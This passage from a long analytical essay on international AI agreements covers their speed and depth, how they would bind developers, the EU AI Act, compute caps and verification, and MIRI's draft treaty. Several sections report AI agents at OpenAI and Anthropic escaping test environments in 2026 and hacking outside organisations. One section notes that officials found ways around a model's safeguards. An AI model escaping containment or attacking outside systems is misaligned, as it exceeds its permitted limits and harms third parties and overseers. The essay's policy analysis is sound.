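| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | About 2 years of negotiation | Binding on states that ratify | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | At most 9 months | Political statement | United States |
| REAIM, February 2026 | At most 17 months | Political statement | Both |
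| New Delhi, February 2026 | At most 12 months | Political statement | Neither |
| US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | 1 week to 4 months | Separate government statements | Neither |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | At most 8 weeks after the September summit | Understanding reported by Bessent | Neither |

The second table covers what the same agreements require.

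| Agreement | Main duties on governments | Verification | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Study risks together, develop national policies | None | None, only a statement of responsibility |
| Council of Europe convention | Protect rights, assess risks, provide remedies | Reports to other members | Indirect, and each state chooses how |
| Paris | Support inclusive and sustainable AI | None | None |
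| REAIM | Keep humans responsible, test military systems | None | None |
| New Delhi | Take part in voluntary initiatives | None | None |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Hold talks, set up an incident channel | None published | None published |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Involve humans in major military action | None published | None |

An agreement can be nonbinding without being shallow. The Basel Accord, for example, set a numerical standard that regulators could write into their rules and check. None of the six nonbinding AI texts contains anything comparable, such as a deadline for reporting an incident or a test that a model must pass before release.

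The incident channel is probably the deepest of the quick commitments, even though it sounds like the least ambitious. Without the agreement, the two governments would have had no dedicated way to warn each other about AI incidents. How much the channel changes depends on whether they use it. It would change almost nothing if it went unused, but a government that reported an embarrassing failure at one of its own companies would be doing something it would otherwise have avoided.

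### Which version of the claim fits?

Of the three versions of the claim, the one about absent powers fits worst. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, and they alone made the 2026 understandings. All four are shallow, so the absence of a major power cannot explain why. At Paris and A Coruña, where one or both stayed out, the remaining governments could have gone ahead with a demanding treaty, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1997, but they didn't adopt stricter terms. They may have seen little point, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which could stay outside.

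The Council of Europe convention complicates this slightly. It has the strictest legal duties of the seven, and China was absent. But American participation seems to have weakened its rules for companies, which suggests that including a major power can make an agreement shallower. This is consistent with the usual reason for leaving out a reluctant government, but it doesn't support the idea that leaving one out makes AI agreements shallow.

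Narrow scope could explain why some of these agreements were quick. The incident channel covers one activity, and the Shenzhen understanding covers one use of AI. But the summit declarations cover safety, jobs, energy, access and development, and they were still reached quickly because they required so little on each subject.

Every quick text was nonbinding, and the one binding text took about two years. The explanation based on legal form therefore seems to fit best, but one binding case is too few to establish a rule. The convention also differed from the declarations in other ways, including its legal detail and the number of drafting sessions. More time doesn't guarantee a result either, as governments discussed autonomous weapons under the UN convention on conventional weapons for a decade from 2014 without producing a treaty.

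A simpler explanation, which covers more of the cases, is that the governments that mattered most did not want to limit their developers. Once everyone accepted that the text would not impose limits, there was little left to bargain about. In terms of the war of attrition model, the gain from winning the argument over wording was small. Each summit also had a fixed date, and leaders wanted something to announce. Negotiators can finish quickly under those conditions, but the agreements are shallow because of what their governments wanted before the talks started.

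None of the seven agreements was demanding, so they can't establish that shallowness is why they were reached quickly. They vary so little in depth that almost any explanation of their speed will appear to fit.

### How the wording of a forecast matters

People can disagree about whether governments will agree on AI because they define an agreement differently. For example, on 25 September, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the leaders had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. The next day, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that they had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. A prediction of "an AI agreement between the United States and China in September 2026" could be judged right or wrong, depending on whether the agreement had to be formal.

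Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that governments will reach a new AI agreement by a certain date, a 20 percent chance that such an agreement would be demanding, and a 50 percent chance that a demanding one would include both the United States and China. With these invented numbers, the chance that governments will reach a demanding agreement that includes both countries by that date is 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6 percent, a tenth of the chance of any new agreement.

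For a fuller comparison, suppose that an undemanding agreement would include both powers 75 percent of the time, since it is easier for them to accept. This number is also invented.

| Question | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be any agreement? | 0.60 | 60% |
| Will there be one that includes both powers? | 0.06 + (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.75) | 42% |
| Will there be a demanding one? | 0.60 × 0.20 | 12% |
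| Will there be a demanding one that includes both powers? | 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.50 | 6% |

The same forecaster could truthfully tell one reporter that an agreement is likely and another that an effective one is very unlikely.

The 50 percent must refer only to demanding agreements, which are less likely to include both powers. Across all agreements in this example, both powers take part 70 percent of the time (42 out of 60). A forecaster who used that figure by mistake would get 8.4 percent instead of 6.

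News of a signing should also change the forecast less than one might expect. If the forecaster learns only that governments have reached an agreement, the chance that it is demanding and includes both powers rises from 6 to 10 percent. If the forecaster learns that both powers have signed, that chance rises to about 14 percent (6 out of 42), which leaves about an 86 percent chance that the agreement is undemanding.

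A useful forecasting question about Miami or any later summit would therefore specify which governments must take part, the date by which they must agree, and what change in behaviour would count as demanding. One example is whether the United States and China will both publish, by the end of 2027, a commitment to report serious AI incidents to each other within 72 hours. Because this covers only what they promise, whether they keep the promise would need a separate forecast, probably a lower one.

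## How would an agreement between states bind a frontier developer?

An international agreement binds the governments that join it. OpenAI and DeepSeek would not be parties, so an agreement would change what they do only if a government turned its promise into a rule they had to follow. That takes several steps after the signing, any of which can fail.

### From a promise to a company's conduct

The agreement has to commit each government to something specific enough to write into law. Legislators can require companies to report certain incidents within 72 hours, for example, but a promise to support safe and inclusive AI is too vague to enact.

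Each government then needs legal power over its companies, and in the United States a treaty doesn't always provide it. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexicans on death row that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In 2008 the Supreme Court held, in *Medellín v. Texas*, that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas, because Congress had not passed a law to carry out the ruling. The United States was still bound under international law, but Texas executed José Medellín that August.

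An AI agreement could meet the same obstacle. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, including one with similar requirements, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

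A president can constrain a frontier developer faster by using powers that Congress has already granted. In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to two new Anthropic models within days of their release, after officials reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). It is unclear whether the powers used for these export restrictions would also let the department limit training or use inside the United States.

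Executive action is also easy to reverse. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

China's central government can impose rules on companies without risking defeat in a legislature. Enforcement is less certain, because local officials often want companies in their area to succeed. After China adopted a clean-air plan in 2013, some local governments under-reported pollution from their industries until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials who see an AI developer as a source of growth and prestige might protect it in the same way.

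A regulator also needs enough access to know whether a company is complying. The American testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no right to demand access, so it relies on developers that volunteer. A draft bill would formally authorise the centre and give it $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

Even a strict rule can apply too late, because most rules take effect when a company releases a model, and developers use their models internally first. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further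 than most rules by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

National security exemptions leave another gap. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the United States and China would probably both insist on a similar exemption. The exemption matters more because a developer can adapt one underlying model for both military and commercial use. A government could also shield a project from inspectors by moving it to the defence ministry.

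Finally, breaking the rule has to be worse for the company than following it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a model provider €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the higher figure is the 3 percent, which is only about 11 days' turnover. A developer that feared losing customers to a rival during a long delay might prefer to pay the fine, so the power to take a model off the market is probably the stronger threat.

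### Three quick agreements

Suppose the United States and China quickly agreed to one of the three deals below. The terms are invented, and the incident channel is more specific than anything the two governments have published.

| | Incident channel | Reports and tests | Verified cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each government's promise | Tell the other about serious AI incidents within 72 hours | Make developers report and test models trained with over 10^26 operations | Allow no training run above 10^27 operations |
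| Domestic rule needed | Companies report incidents to their own government | Companies declare large runs and submit models before release | Companies get approval for large runs |
| What the regulator must see | Incident records | Training records and the model | Chips, data centres and what they are running |
| Change for a developer on the first day | None, unless the domestic rule is already in force | It must declare large runs and hold back untested models | It must stop or shrink any larger run |
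| Easiest way round | Call the incident minor | Keep the model inside the company | Split the run or hide part of it |

The speed of the incident channel depends on how soon companies report to their own government. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. If Washington set the same deadline and then took its full 72 hours to notify Beijing, Beijing might not hear until day 18. With a 24-hour domestic deadline, it would hear by day 4. In practice the wait could be longer, because California's reports go to a state emergency office.

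A duty to report serious incidents would hardly change the company's daily work, though someone with authority would have to decide what counts as serious. The duty would become demanding after an accident, when the company might have to disclose an embarrassing failure before it understood the cause. A government worried about revealing secrets to its rival could classify the incident as minor, and the rival might find out only if a victim spoke up.

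A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so the second agreement's duty would mainly apply to companies with very large clusters. A developer that already gives CAISI early access would do much the same as before, but could no longer refuse it.

Required testing limits what a company may build only if a bad result has consequences. Without a pass mark in the agreement, a developer could learn that its model was dangerous and release it anyway. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing before release for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But testing before release would have come too late to stop the agents that escaped in 2026. A compute threshold can also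 miss a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one.

The cap is the only one of the three that would directly limit development. A cluster of 500,000 of the same chips would take about 58 days to reach 10^27 operations. A developer with a longer run under way would have to stop it at the limit, cancel any planned larger runs, and give inspectors a list of its chips and sites.

The developer could still complete six training runs a year at the cap, or use the chips to serve customers and look for better training methods. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a run at the cap would achieve as much after two years as a run eight times larger would have at the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would also restrict some research,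 partly for this reason.

Inspectors would need to tell one forbidden run from many permitted jobs on the same chips, without learning how the company trains its models. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, calls this a "security-transparency tradeoff". It proposes AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. That could make some compliance automatic, but the article focuses on agents deployed by states and sets aside those deployed by private companies. Such agents also wouldn't stop a company's engineers from starting a run above the cap themselves.

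The incident channel could be ready soonest because it needs no inspections. The cap would raise the kind of dispute over inspections that the 1963 test ban avoided.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU has already taken most of these steps. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so it is a useful test of whether governments can constrain developers based elsewhere.

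Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They have to evaluate their models, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The smaller cluster above would reach that number in about three days.

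These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to follow the law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that most leading Western developers signed it, with Meta the notable exception. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list in August 2025. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do. The code gives companies less time to report incidents than California's law does. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two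 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

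OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the escaped agents. The office found the documents insufficient and made formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had neither fined nor formally charged either company over the escapes.

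The main legal difficulty is that the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The act's preamble gives this argument some support, because it says models posing systemic risks should always be subject to the relevant duties. If the argument fails, the act would not cover one of the most alarming kinds of AI failure so far.

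The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and others warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Decisive enforcement could also provoke Washington. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

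There is little evidence yet that the act has changed how companies build models. Companies have written documents, signed the code and answered questions, so the Commission knows more than it did. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks late. But no developer appears to have publicly cancelled or shrunk a training run because of the act, and much of the code resembles what the leading companies were already doing.

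The pattern is similar in American states, where CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most ambitious bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Such laws require little change from companies that already follow the practice, even if the fines are large, but they make it harder for those companies to abandon it later.

### What companies promised in Seoul

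At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, made safety promises that no law required. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, defining the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Four more companies joined later.

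In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 companies with published frameworks. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit began, so the pledge can't explain those. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in the weeks around the deadline, which suggests that the pledge had some effect. xAI's version was a draft, which the company did not finish until August.

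Publishing a safety framework is much easier than delaying a product to comply with it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published its safety report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul pledge, but Google said it was keeping its commitments. The pledge called for transparency but set no deadline for publishing each model's test results, so the two sides could read it differently.

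In the most systematic study of this kind, Wang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Those low scores partly reflect secrecy, because a company may guard its models well but disclose little about how it does so.

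Companies also wrote the Seoul thresholds themselves, judge whether they have crossed them, and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A law would weaken this reason for lowering standards because it would also bind a company's rivals, except those in countries it did not cover.

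### Leverage over outsiders

Without the United States and China, an agreement could not give inspectors access to most frontier developers. To bind these companies, the remaining governments would need to control something the companies want.

States could set conditions for access to their markets, as *Treaty-Following AI* suggests and the EU already does. This gives companies a reason to comply, but it affects sales more than training. In 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for some of its Llama models, citing uncertainty about European regulation. It kept developing the models and offered them elsewhere. An agreement covering several large markets would be harder to avoid, particularly for a company that needed revenue from those markets to fund its next model.

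Chips might provide more direct leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Together, their governments could in theory block sales to any developer that broke the rules.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would find it very hard to cut off an American company's chip supply. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives the United States influence over where they go, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. Control over the chip supply is therefore more useful for an agreement that the United States supports. The United States already restricts sales to China, which has given Chinese companies a strong reason to develop alternatives. Cutting off new chips would also not affect those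 already in data centres.

If a compute cap covered only training on members' territory, a developer could also avoid it by renting chips in a non-member country. Extending the cap to training that members' companies do abroad would prevent this, provided that foreign data centres reported who was using them. Even without this extension, moving the largest training runs would be slow, because few sites have enough chips and electricity.

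The activity can also change form. A company facing a cap on training might use more compute for research or for each answer its models give. If a developer outside the agreement publishes a model that anyone can download, companies inside can build on it without a large training run, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

### Do the leading powers want an agreement?

All of this assumes that governments want to constrain their developers. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no leading AI power has an incentive to propose terms the others could accept. The United States could regulate its own developers through state or federal institutions, so it needs little from other countries. A plan led by China without equal American support would probably fail, because other countries want to keep their access to American chips and models. Leicht thinks smaller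 powers know less about AI than the governments they want to restrain and have almost no leverage over them.

Verification makes an agreement worse for both leading powers because it could expose models and training methods that they regard as strategic assets. Even a government that favoured some limits might decide that the inspections were too risky.

Leicht also doubts that governments can negotiate quickly enough. They are still changing their minds about what AI is for and how much it matters, and each change can reopen earlier compromises. The EU's AI Act began as fairly technical market regulation, then almost failed once AI became a more prominent political issue. Talks that began with copyright or jobs could go wrong in the same way if leaders came to see AI as mainly a military matter.

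But Leicht does expect some agreements, either narrow ones that follow a crisis or ones reached when a race grows too expensive, as he believes happened with battleships in 1922. He therefore recommends preparing short proposals that leaders could adopt separately in an emergency. A sudden change in incentives would make such a deal fast, and its quality would depend on this preparation.

Researchers who favour a US–China agreement would reply that domestic regulation doesn't protect a country from accidents abroad. Neither country's laws can stop the other's companies from losing control of their agents, so each government has a selfish reason to want the other to be careful. The escapes of 2026 strengthen this argument, because agents that reach the internet can attack computers anywhere. But only governments that take the danger seriously find it persuasive, and Trump has given more weight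 to keeping the American lead.

They have a partial answer on verification too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent ways for states to check large-scale AI work while protecting secrets, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. According to the report, however, many of the technologies don't exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) suggest that rivals could develop verification methods together at relatively low risk, which could make inspections less burdensome before anyone had to accept them. So Leicht's objection is strong against an agreement reached now, but weaker against one reached in several years.

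Elections can also change incentives. According to Uuk, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, helped by voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and the EU has renewed its push for a global pact. But Congress can't negotiate with China, and a treaty would still need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Supporters of a coalition of other states point out that it doesn't have to wait for the United States or China. Its members could agree on common tests and reporting rules, make market access depend on them, and invite both countries to join later. The landmine ban began in a similar way, although the major military powers never joined. A coalition might achieve more by trying out rules that the United States and China could adopt after an accident. Those rules would also supply some of the ready-made proposals that Leicht wants.

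So far, events have mostly fitted Leicht's account. The US–China understandings of 2026 were narrow and followed a summer of incidents. The June restrictions on Anthropic showed that Washington could act against an American developer without a foreign partner. The clearest evidence against his account would be if the United States or China let the other check its developers' chips or models, but neither has publicly offered to do so.

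## Could a shallow AI agreement be strengthened in time?

Governments could accept an agreement as shallow as the US–China understandings of 2026 and tighten it later. Whether that would be soon enough depends on how long it takes and how much AI changes in the meantime. The Montreal Protocol's members first promised to halve CFC use, and 33 months later they promised to end it. A tonne of CFCs did about as much damage in 1990 as in 1987, but AI models would probably become far more capable over a similar period.

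### How much AI changes during the wait

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress partly by "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

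If that rate continued, time horizons would grow about 10-fold in a year (2^(12/3.6)) and about 575-fold in 33 months (2^(33/3.6)). The table also gives the slower rate that METR reported in March 2025, one doubling every seven months. The last column shows how quickly a fixed limit on training computation becomes less restrictive as training methods improve.

| Length of wait | Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | What a fixed training limit allows |
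|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| 33 months | 575 times | 26 times | 21 times |
| 3 years | 1,000 times | 35 times | 27 times |
| 4 years | 10,000 times | 120 times | 81 times |

These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast. Multiplying 27 hours by 575 gives nearly eight years of full-time work, and nobody has tasks that long to test a model on.

The last column is probably the most useful to a negotiator. It relies on an estimate, cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, after 33 months a developer could stay under a fixed limit on computation and train a model that would have needed 21 times the limit at the start. Other terms don't weaken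 in this way. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours would mean the same thing three years later, although there might be many more incidents to report.

### What time horizons leave out

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear answers a computer can score. The people whose working times set the scale knew little about each project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire, rather than an experienced employee, two hours.

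Models do worse when work requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

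Equal multiples don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. It changed by less than 10 percent in every variation ErnestScribbler (2026) tried in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Over 33 months, though, a 10 percent error in the doubling time, in either direction, would mean growth of anywhere from about 320-fold to 1,160-fold.

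The rate could also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence from the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

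Governments can sometimes tighten an agreement in less than 33 months. FATF adopted its first recommendations on terrorist financing about seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would grow by a little over a third in seven weeks.

### An estimate of four years

In 2023 a researcher posted a forecast on an online forum of how long the United States and China would take to sign an agreement on rules for large training runs. The forecast period began when political leaders and the public had become so alarmed about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures were possible. The researcher expected signing to take about four years from that point, with a 90 percent chance of it taking between two and eight. This assumed that the two governments would negotiate seriously, which the researcher thought about 40 percent likely even after such alarm and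 a strong push from advocates.

The forecast began with average negotiating times for five groups of past agreements.

| Group of agreements | Average time (years) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 3.4 | 10% |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20% |
| Inspection agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 9.4 | 20% |
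| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 3.2 | 30% |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. The researcher shortened it to four, mainly because frightened governments would have more reason to hurry than most governments in these groups had.

The weights are a matter of judgment, and the IAEA inspection agreements have a large effect on the average, which would be 3.3 years without them. Those agreements may be a poor guide to an emergency, but they are also the group most concerned with inspections, which an agreement on training runs would need. The times behind the averages also vary a lot. In the first group alone, the Moscow Treaty took under five months and START took nine years.

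The forecast predates the escapes of AI agents in 2026 and the US–China dialogue. It was also about reaching a demanding agreement from scratch, so it doesn't show how much time a shallow agreement would save. Among possible preparations, the researcher most favoured developing and testing ways to monitor how companies use AI chips. Governments could begin this work without agreeing to any limits.

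### What a shallow start could build

The best argument for starting with a shallow agreement is that some of the work on a strict one, most clearly verification, can't be rushed. Trials at a few data centres could show how a determined cheat might fool the inspectors' equipment before either country had to rely on it. But a shallow agreement helps only if it includes such trials, and nothing published from the 2026 summits includes them.

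Agreeing on definitions also takes time. The United States and China have not said what counts as an AI incident, and a limit on training would raise harder questions. If "training" meant only the first stage of building a model, a company could stop at the limit, then keep training the model and call it fine-tuning. Scher and colleagues count both stages, and their draft gives 20 definitions before the first limit. The Chernobyl negotiators, by contrast, already had guidelines to start from.

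Working contacts helped the United States and Russia agree quickly on Syria's chemical weapons, and the US–China incident channel could help those two countries agree quickly on AI. A shallow agreement can also give governments a text to tighten after a crisis, as FATF's recommendations did in 2001. An AI body that already had members and staff could propose stricter terms while leaders were still alarmed. Governments could prepare much of this without an agreement, as Leicht recommends, but officials from rival countries may find it hard to work together without one.

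### What it could cost

A weak agreement can relieve the pressure for a stronger one, as the 1963 test ban may have done. There is little evidence yet that this has happened with AI. Two months after agreeing to a dialogue and an incident channel, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", so the first agreement did not prevent a second. But neither agreement is known to limit development, and one that fixed the most visible problem might do more to reduce public concern.

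Training-compute thresholds can become obsolete quickly. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, according to a figure that Scher and colleagues cite. That is less than half the EU's threshold for its strictest duties and a twenty-fifth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, so a government relying on either threshold alone would have missed the model.

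A shallow agreement can also reward delay. If governments expect strict limits later, each has a reason to build data centres and train large models first, especially if the limits are likely to reflect what each country already has. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators avoided this problem by measuring cuts from 1986, a year already over. An AI agreement could also use a past date, but a country that was behind on that date would object to staying behind. Scher and colleagues add that chips become harder to track as they spread, and that governments may start hiding facilities once they see AI as a source of military power.

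### A draft that begins with strict limits

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards such systems, potentially for decades.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
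| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s together | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat verification | Restricted |

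The chip rule is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can together perform at most 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At half that speed, they would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10^22. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule but would struggle to break the ban.

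The research restrictions are meant to keep better methods from making the limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

To find existing chips, governments would use sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and surprise inspections. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Checking the research restrictions would involve interviewing researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. The coalition would deny chips to countries outside it and could impose sanctions or disrupt their projects.

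Scher and colleagues want these limits early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires more intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues also think making superintelligence safe may take decades.

They acknowledge that their proposal would give up some benefits of AI, risk the American lead and create powers that a government could abuse. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify these downsides. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or that inspectors would miss too many chips, could reasonably reject the proposal.

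They also accept that governments are not ready to sign it, so they describe a possible path in stages. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential lists of data centres and important AI systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate the limits and test the inspections only after these steps. The incident channel promised in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither government has agreed to exchange lists or announce training runs.

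Scher and colleagues present these stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. A parallel text, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advises against taking smaller steps first, calling the situation "already clearly out-of-hand". That is a good reason to prepare strict terms now, but while governments refuse them, the practical alternative to a shallow agreement may be no agreement.

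### When should the limits end?

Governments may be more willing to accept strict limits if they know how they could get out of them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, examines this for a cap on training computation that China and the members of NATO have signed. It reviews earlier treaties, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and finds that they mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave, and that none sets out what would have to be achieved before the whole treaty could end.

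Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap by whether they reflect the danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to check but does not depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but governments could disagree with its verdict. A period without serious incidents would be only weak evidence of safety, because the models in use under the cap would be less capable than those that came after it.

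Finke therefore recommends starting the cap immediately and later settling the conditions for relaxing it. A new organisation would have five years to propose those conditions. If the governments could not agree by then, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a government could leave earlier with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. Under the MIRI draft, a departing country would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

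This reverses the order that governments followed on ozone. In 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. They agreed on cuts in Montreal two years later. Finke argues that AI moves too fast for this approach, whereas ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear. The difference in pace supports that argument for limits on training, but less clearly for incident reporting or inspections, which governments can improve while AI advances.

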